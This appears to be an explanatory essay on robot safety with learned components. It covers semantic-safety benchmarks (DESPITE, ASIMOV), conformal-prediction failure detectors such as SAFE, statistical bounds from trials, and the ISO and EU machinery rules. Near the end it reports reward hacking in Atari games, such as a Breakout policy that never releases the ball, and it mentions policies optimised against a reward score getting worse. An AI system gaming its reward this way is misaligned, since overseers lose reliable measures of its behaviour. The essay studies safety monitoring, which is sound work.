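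The models missed kinds of danger that reward models also miss. Unsafe plans were more likely when the harm would fall on surrounding objects, such as something next to the robot's target, than when a person was at risk. They were also more likely when the safe plan took extra steps. A real kitchen offers many actions that are unrelated to the task or the danger. Adding such actions to the tests lowered GPT-5-mini's rate of safe plans by 22.9 points, although it still found working plans almost every time.

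DESPITE is easier than reality in one respect, because the models are told in text that a child is nearby and don't have to detect the child in a camera image. But it is also harder, because its 1,044 tasks had proved difficult for a panel of models and it requires a plan rather than a list of hazards. A model may name a danger when asked and still overlook it while planning. Wu and colleagues' Inspectors recovered 98% of missing rules after fine-tuning on similar scenes, which suggests this is the case. That would favour designs like VLTSafe, which query the model about hazards separately, over a planner that has to account for them unprompted.

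The program's verdicts are perfectly repeatable, but they are also only as sound as the danger conditions it checks. A language model wrote the tasks, and human reviewers rejected about a third of those that had passed the automatic checks. Some of the remaining tasks are debatable. In one, pouring cleaning solution onto a rag before wiping a television counts as dangerous because the rag may drip, while spraying the screen directly counts as safe. Common advice is to dampen the cloth and keep spray off the screen.

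### Robot constitutions and the ASIMOV benchmarks

Google DeepMind has used constitutions to choose constraints for robots. These are lists of general principles in plain language that guide a robot's behaviour, in the tradition of Isaac Asimov's three laws. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) compares many constitutions, some written by people and some generated by models, on a benchmark called ASIMOV. Automatic amendments to one generated constitution raised its alignment rate on the benchmark from 68.7% to 80.6%, a large gain from editing text alone, but almost a fifth of the cases were still wrong. A constitution also only influences the model that reads it, so a controller has to enforce the constraints.

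A second version, ASIMOV-2.0, appeared with *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025). It adds videos, tasks with physical limits, and more injury scenarios from real life. In one task, the robot can carry 10 kilograms per arm and must point to the objects it may lift. One question about the videos requires a model to identify the last moment when an intervention could have prevented the injury. The model must therefore judge from the video where the unsafe set begins, which is the same boundary that a latent safety filter computes.

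The newest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests a model that directs other programs. In Google's Gemini Robotics 2 family, the reasoning model Gemini Robotics ER 2 plans the task and hands the movements to a separate action model. Parada (2026) explains in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that the benchmark measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when uncertain. Reward models usually cannot express these decisions.

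Google reports that ER 2 did better than its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. In one test, ER 2 stopped a humanoid robot when a person was close and let the robot resume only when the area was clear. These results do not establish how often a robot would fail to stop, and Google makes no promise about that rate. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the stopping feature as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

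Google DeepMind relies instead on layers of semantic, physical and operational safeguards, which it compares to slices of Swiss cheese that each have holes but together stop most accidents. Its *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card* recommends combining the learned action model with a reasoning model for semantic safety and with safety-critical controllers, built for the particular robot, that prevent collisions and limit force.

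Layers help most when several of them can catch the same hazard. If the reasoning model fails to detect a person, a collision controller with its own sensors may still stop the arm. But if the reasoning model has the robot leave a knife within a child's reach, nothing triggers the collision and force controllers, and that model was the only automatic layer that could have recognised the hazard.

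## Statistical evidence and what safety rules demand of learned components

Nobody can prove that a learned model will recognise a knife left within a child's reach. Any claim about how often it fails has to come from trials, and its strength depends on how many trials were run, who judged them and what has changed since.

### Counting clean trials

Suppose a robot carries the pot to the table $n$ times without touching anyone. If the chance of a violation is $p$ in every run and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

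$$(1-p)^n=0.05\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac3n$$

A test of 3,000 runs with no violations supports the claim that the violation rate is below one in a thousand. A test plan that allows one violation needs about 4,750 runs to support the same claim.

Independence is hard to achieve. If engineers test the robot 100 times in each of 30 kitchens, they have 3,000 runs. But if the kitchen's layout determines whether the pot hits anyone, the runs amount to only 30 independent trials, and the bound is about 10%.

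The evidence from clean runs also depends on how reliably the judge detects violations. If a reward model does the counting and detects only a random quarter of violations, 3,000 apparently clean runs support an upper bound of about 0.4% on the violation rate, four times the bound for a perfect judge. If the model never detects some kind of violation, the count places no limit on how often that kind occurs.

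### Why retraining resets the count

A clean record applies only to the policy that produced it. In the drawer experiments, training on Robometer's scores nearly tripled the physical arm's rate of wrong-object failures, so a bound on that rate from the starting policy's runs would have been badly wrong afterwards. Behaviour that was too rare to appear in the test can also become common when a policy is optimised against a score. As Liang and colleagues point out, engineers must also refit detectors that use a policy's internal features each time there is a new policy.

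Choosing the best of several tested versions can also make its test results misleading. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a policy on 300 runs each, and every version has a true violation rate of 1%. Any one version has about a 5% chance of showing no violations, but the chance that at least one of the 20 shows none is 63%. If the team releases that version and claims its violation rate is below 1%, the claim is false.

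The remedy is to choose a candidate with one set of data and test it with another. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes a way to train language models that does this. The method selects a candidate on the first set, uses the second to compute an upper bound on the candidate's unsafe behaviour, and returns "No Solution Found" if the bound is too high. A robotics team could do the same, but repeated attempts on the same test set would bring back the original problem.

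### How SAFE sets its alarm threshold

Conformal prediction sets an alarm threshold that keeps one kind of error below a chosen rate. The failure detector mentioned at the beginning, *SAFE* (2025), uses this method. At each step, a small network computes a failure score from the internal features of a vision-language-action model. The network is trained on both successful and failed rollouts, each with one label for whether the robot completed the task. Conformal prediction then sets the threshold using only successful rollouts.

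A simplified version of the method uses one number per rollout. Engineers record 19 successful rollouts and note the highest failure score in each. If the next successful rollout comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the other 19. If the threshold is the highest of those 19 scores, at most 5% of successful rollouts will set off the alarm. In general, for $N$ rollouts and a permitted false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, where

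$$k=\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

The argument holds for any score and requires only that the old and new rollouts be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

SAFE's threshold varies over time, since a score that is normal late in a run may be alarming near the start. At step $t$ the threshold is $\mu_t+h_t$, where $\mu_t$ is the average score of successful rollouts at that step and $h_t$ is a margin. The calibration makes the margin wide enough that

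$$P\big(s_t>\mu_t+h_t\text{ at some step }t\;\big|\;\text{the rollout succeeds}\big)\le\alpha$$

The condition after the bar restricts the guarantee to successful rollouts, so the guarantee does not limit how many failures a detector misses. A detector whose score is always zero satisfies the guarantee because it never raises an alarm, yet it misses every failure.

It also does not give the probability that an alarm is real. Suppose 2% of rollouts fail, and the detector flags 80% of the failures and 10% of the successes. Then only about 14% of its alarms are real.

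"Success" here means only that the robot completed the task, so the calibration set could include a run in which the robot scalds someone. A high failure score at the moment of the scald would then raise the threshold.

### SAFE's results, and what happens when conditions change

On unseen tasks from four simulated benchmarks, the better version of SAFE scored a random failure above a random success 78% of the time, compared with 74% for the best alternative. Its figure on the training tasks was only slightly higher, at 81%. SAFE also did best on a real arm, for which the team collected 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks. It takes less than a millisecond per step, and in some simulated tests it could raise the alarm before the point where a person thought someone should intervene.

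These results are useful for a detector that has to work on unfamiliar tasks. But the team calibrated the threshold on familiar tasks and tested it on unfamiliar ones. Exchangeability is doubtful in that case, so the limit on false alarms may not hold. Newer detectors have the same problem. *FailureSpot* (2026) reuses SAFE's calibration method, also with successful runs of familiar tasks, and *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) acknowledges that worn hardware or drifting sensors can undermine this kind of guarantee.

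*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a change of conditions can affect failure detection by testing SAFE on a real arm with new objects, new tasks, clutter, different lighting and altered starting positions. The table shows F1 scores for detecting failures in two policies, averaged over nine settings of $\alpha$.

| Detector | Policy $\pi_0$ | Policy $\pi_0$-FAST |
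|---|---|---|
| Always answers "failure" | 0.732 | 0.765 |
| SAFE | 0.409 | 0.748 |
| SAFECAST | 0.541 | 0.805 |

SAFE scored lower than a program that always predicts failure. That program is useless as an alarm and scores well partly because failures were common, but SAFE's low score for $\pi_0$ is still a bad sign. SAFECAST adds runs with distracting objects and reworded instructions to both training and calibration. This improved the results for both policies, but the $\pi_0$ score remained below the trivial program's. Rajaprakash and colleagues claim only that the added runs resemble the expected conditions more closely, not that they restore exchangeability.

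*Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) describes its false-alarm level as approximate because it leaves out the "+1" in the formula for $k$. With 20 calibration runs and $\alpha=0.05$, that omission would set the threshold at the second-highest score instead of the highest and raise the chance of a false alarm to 2 in 21, nearly twice the intended rate.

### Calibrating on failures

For safety, missing a danger is a more important error than raising a false alarm. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, control missed dangers by calibrating on dangerous situations instead of safe ones. The same ranking argument then limits the share of dangers that pass without an alarm. With $M$ recorded dangers, this limit cannot go below $1/(M+1)$ unless the alarm always sounds. Limiting the miss rate to 5% therefore takes at least 19 recorded dangers, and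 limiting it to 0.1% takes at least 999.

In a test on simulated grasps, the score was a network's estimate of whether each grasp would succeed. At a permitted miss rate of 5%, the system missed 5% of the failing grasps and gave a false alarm for 11% of the good ones. At 10%, it missed 10% of the failing grasps and gave a false alarm for 4% of the good ones. In a driving test with only 50 to 70 dangerous examples for calibration, the false alarm rate stayed well below 1%.

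Luo and colleagues then replaced the grasp score with random numbers. The miss rate stayed within its limit, but only because the alarm went off for 90% to 95% of the good grasps. So the guarantee does not show that the score is informative. If a reward model cannot tell a scald from a normal delivery, calibration will produce an alarm that goes off for almost every delivery.

Conformal prediction can meet a 5% limit with 30 examples, whereas the counting rule bounds a fixed detector's miss rate at only about 10%, even if the detector catches all 30 dangers in a test. Conformal prediction needs fewer examples because its guarantee is weaker, applying only to the average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. In the example with 19 rollouts, the threshold from any one set has a 38% chance of an error rate above 5%, and a 14% chance of one above 10%. *Failure Prediction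 with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) reports the same effect in experiments: the average met the limit, but many individual predictors did not. Its alternative, based on PAC-Bayes bounds, lets the designer choose how small the chance of a bad predictor should be.

A system that misses 5% of dangers on average can also have a much higher miss rate in the rain or when the person is a small child. Luo and colleagues add that a single driver, who will probably face at most one collision, has more reason to be reassured than a company with a large fleet, whose cars could all miss dangers at the same time.

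### Failures that people flag

Luo and colleagues' method needs a measurable definition of danger. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) rely instead on a person who watches a policy, possibly in simulation, and stops each run when it first looks unsafe. The system stores the state at that moment and later raises an alarm whenever the robot comes within a distance $r$ of any stored state.

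To choose $r$, the system measures the distance from each stored state to its nearest stored neighbour and sorts the results. With 25 stored states and a permitted miss rate of 20%, $r$ is the 21st smallest distance. The lowest miss rate that 25 examples can support is 1 in 26, or 3.8%. The researchers also developed a version that uses safe states to reduce false alarms.

In one simulation, a drone's original controller crashed in 52% of the demonstrations because it had no information about where the obstacles were. With the alarm, none of 50 test flights ended in a collision. The theoretical guarantee is weaker, because if 52% of flights would become unsafe and the alarm misses at most 20% of those, up to about 10% of flights could still become unsafe without warning. By the counting rule, 50 flights without a collision support an upper bound of about 6% on the collision rate.

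In the proof, an alarm counts as successful even if it sounds only at the moment the person would have stopped the run, which may be too late. Feldman and colleagues therefore suggest stopping runs early, or marking a state several steps before the failure, which brings the labels closer to the unsafe set.

The guarantee also assumes that future errors come from the same policy in the same conditions. Training the policy to avoid the alarm would change which errors occur, so the researchers would have to collect a new set of errors.

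### Bounds when the reward itself is uncertain

The methods so far start from people's verdicts on what counts as a failure. Another line of work asks how much a policy might lose when nobody knows the true reward and only demonstrations are available. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the loss of a policy $\pi$ under a reward $R$ as

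$$L(\pi,R)=V_R^*-V_R^{\pi}$$

where $V_R^*$ is the highest expected return that any policy could achieve and $V_R^\pi$ is the return of the policy in question. Many rewards can explain the same demonstrations, so their program draws a large sample of plausible ones. Each reward's probability depends on how well it explains the demonstrations $D$:

$$P(R\mid D)\;\propto\;P(D\mid R)\,P(R)$$

The program computes the loss under each sampled reward, sorts the losses and uses one near the top as an upper bound. With 1,000 independent samples, we can be 95% confident that the loss is no higher than the 961st smallest value for at least 95% of plausible rewards.

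In a simulated driving task, a single demonstration of collision-free driving was enough to rank three policies correctly. The bound on the loss was 0.85 for a policy that avoided other cars, 1.09 for one that ignored them and 2.44 for one that tried to hit them. A simpler method, which compared how often each policy and the demonstrator were in each lane or in a collision, ranked the policy that avoided other cars last. This was because it preferred the right-hand lane, unlike the demonstrator, and that difference outweighed the other policies' collisions.

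The bound assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the program already has, that all weightings are equally likely before the demonstrations, and that the demonstrator chooses better actions more often, to a degree set by a parameter $c$. Computing the bound also requires a model of the environment or a simulator, to work out good behaviour for each sampled reward. When 20% of a demonstrator's actions were random, setting $c$ to 50, which treats the demonstrations as nearly perfect, often gave a bound below the true loss. Values between 1 and 10 gave accurate bounds. The "95% confidence" accounts only for the limited number of sampled rewards, so drawing more samples does not correct a wrong $c$ or a missing feature.

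In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) made the method fast enough for video games by learning from rankings of demonstrations with the Bradley–Terry model. For each policy, they calculated a lower bound, the return it would exceed under 95% of plausible rewards. In Beam Rider, a policy that did nothing had a higher predicted average return than any of the four trained policies (102.5 against at most 57.6), because it survived until the game timed out. Its lower bound of −1,557 showed that this high average was misleading.

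The same check failed in Breakout. A policy that never released the ball had a lower bound of 1.0, above the 0.5 of a weak policy that scored some points. The best policy, with a true average score of 401, had a lower bound of −370, so a cautious engineer would have rejected it. The bounds became sensible only after the researchers noticed the reward hacking, labeled it as bad, and added one run from each of these two policies to the rankings.

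Later work uses such bounds for other decisions. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, 2022) uses them to let a robot judge whether it has seen enough demonstrations. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the value of actions on which networks or human annotators disagree. It explicitly assumes that this disagreement limits how wrong the reward can be. That is a strong assumption for safety, because networks with the same gap in their training data can all make the same mistake, as they did when the simulated car reached the slippery patch.

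All of these bounds concern total reward, so even a correct one does not enforce a constraint.

### Failure rates per hour

Safety engineers set their targets in a different unit, dangerous failures per hour. ISO 13849-1, an international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, has five performance levels, from a to e, each corresponding to a range of these failure rates. The third column of the table shows the result of applying the counting rule to the upper end of each range, and the last column gives that result in years for one machine running day and night.

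| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Years for one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | 30,000 | 3.4 |
| b | $3\times10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 300,000 | 34 |
| c | $10^{-6}$ to $3\times10^{-6}$ | 1 million | 114 |
| d | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 3 million | 342 |
| e | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 30 million | 3,425 |

Level d has long been the usual requirement for the safety functions of industrial robots. A fleet of 1,000 robots could collect three million hours of operation in about four months, but if the learned component were updated during that time, the count would have to start again from zero.

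To establish these levels, manufacturers normally calculate the failure rate instead of waiting to observe it. They use the known failure rates of switches, relays and processors, and account for how well the design detects faults or duplicates critical parts. The calculated rates cover random hardware failures. For software mistakes, the standard relies on careful specification, review and testing. A reward model can overlook a hand without any part having broken. It will probably make the same mistake whenever it receives a similar image, and manufacturers have no component data from which to calculate how often that will happen.

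Comparing rates still gives a sense of the gap. Suppose someone reaches into the path of the pot once an hour, and an alarm calibrated on failures misses 5% of these events. The alarm then has 0.05 dangerous failures per hour, which is 50,000 times the upper limit for level d. Engineers would need about a million recorded dangerous events to reach that limit by conformal calibration.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

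The European Union's new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 deals with machine learning directly. It has been in force since July 2023 but is due to apply only from 20 January 2027. As of December 2026, manufacturers still work under the directive it replaces, the Machinery Directive of 2006. Unlike ISO 10218, the regulation also covers machines for use at home.

The EU Machinery Regulation allows learned safety functions, but its list of high-risk products includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, and machines that have such systems built in. The manufacturer cannot assess the compliance of these products alone, and an independent organisation, called a notified body, must take part. It is less clear whether "self-evolving" covers a network that stops learning before the robot goes on sale, as most reward models would.

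The regulation also sets requirements for autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour. Their control systems must not make them act outside their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. The limit to a defined task is hard to meet for a robot that is supposed to do whatever a household asks. Software that performs a safety function must record data about its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must make it possible to keep the data for a year. The regulation gives no numerical failure rates, which is one reason manufacturers turn to standards such as ISO 13849-1.

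### Robots that have to balance

Humanoids make the problem harder because they fall over if they lose power. ISO is still developing ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots that keep themselves upright by active control, so manufacturers do not yet have an international standard written for this hazard.

Engineers can keep learned components out of the safety function of a bolted-down arm, because a conventional circuit can apply the brakes whatever the network does. But the controller that brings a humanoid safely to a halt may itself be a learned policy. Even with a perfect alarm, safety would then depend on the policy keeping the robot balanced after every alarm.

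### Could a reward model be the safety function?

The European rules in principle allow a reward model to perform a safety function. A manufacturer could define what the model must detect, under which conditions and how quickly, and ask a notified body to assess the evidence. The evidence for today's reward models would be poor. They miss most setbacks in tests on real videos, they usually cannot report when the camera view is too limited to judge, and nobody has shown a miss rate anywhere near what the performance levels require.

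Feng and colleagues point to guidance on learned components in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI. It discusses both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions around AI-controlled equipment. Because it is a technical report, it sets no requirements for a product to meet.

The second arrangement is much easier to justify. The reward model can signal the robot to slow down, stop or call for help, while conventional functions enforce the limits on distance, speed and force, and the reward model cannot override them. It may then prevent some accidents that those functions would not. But the manufacturer cannot count on that when calculating a performance level, so the conventional functions must meet their targets even if the reward model never sends a signal.
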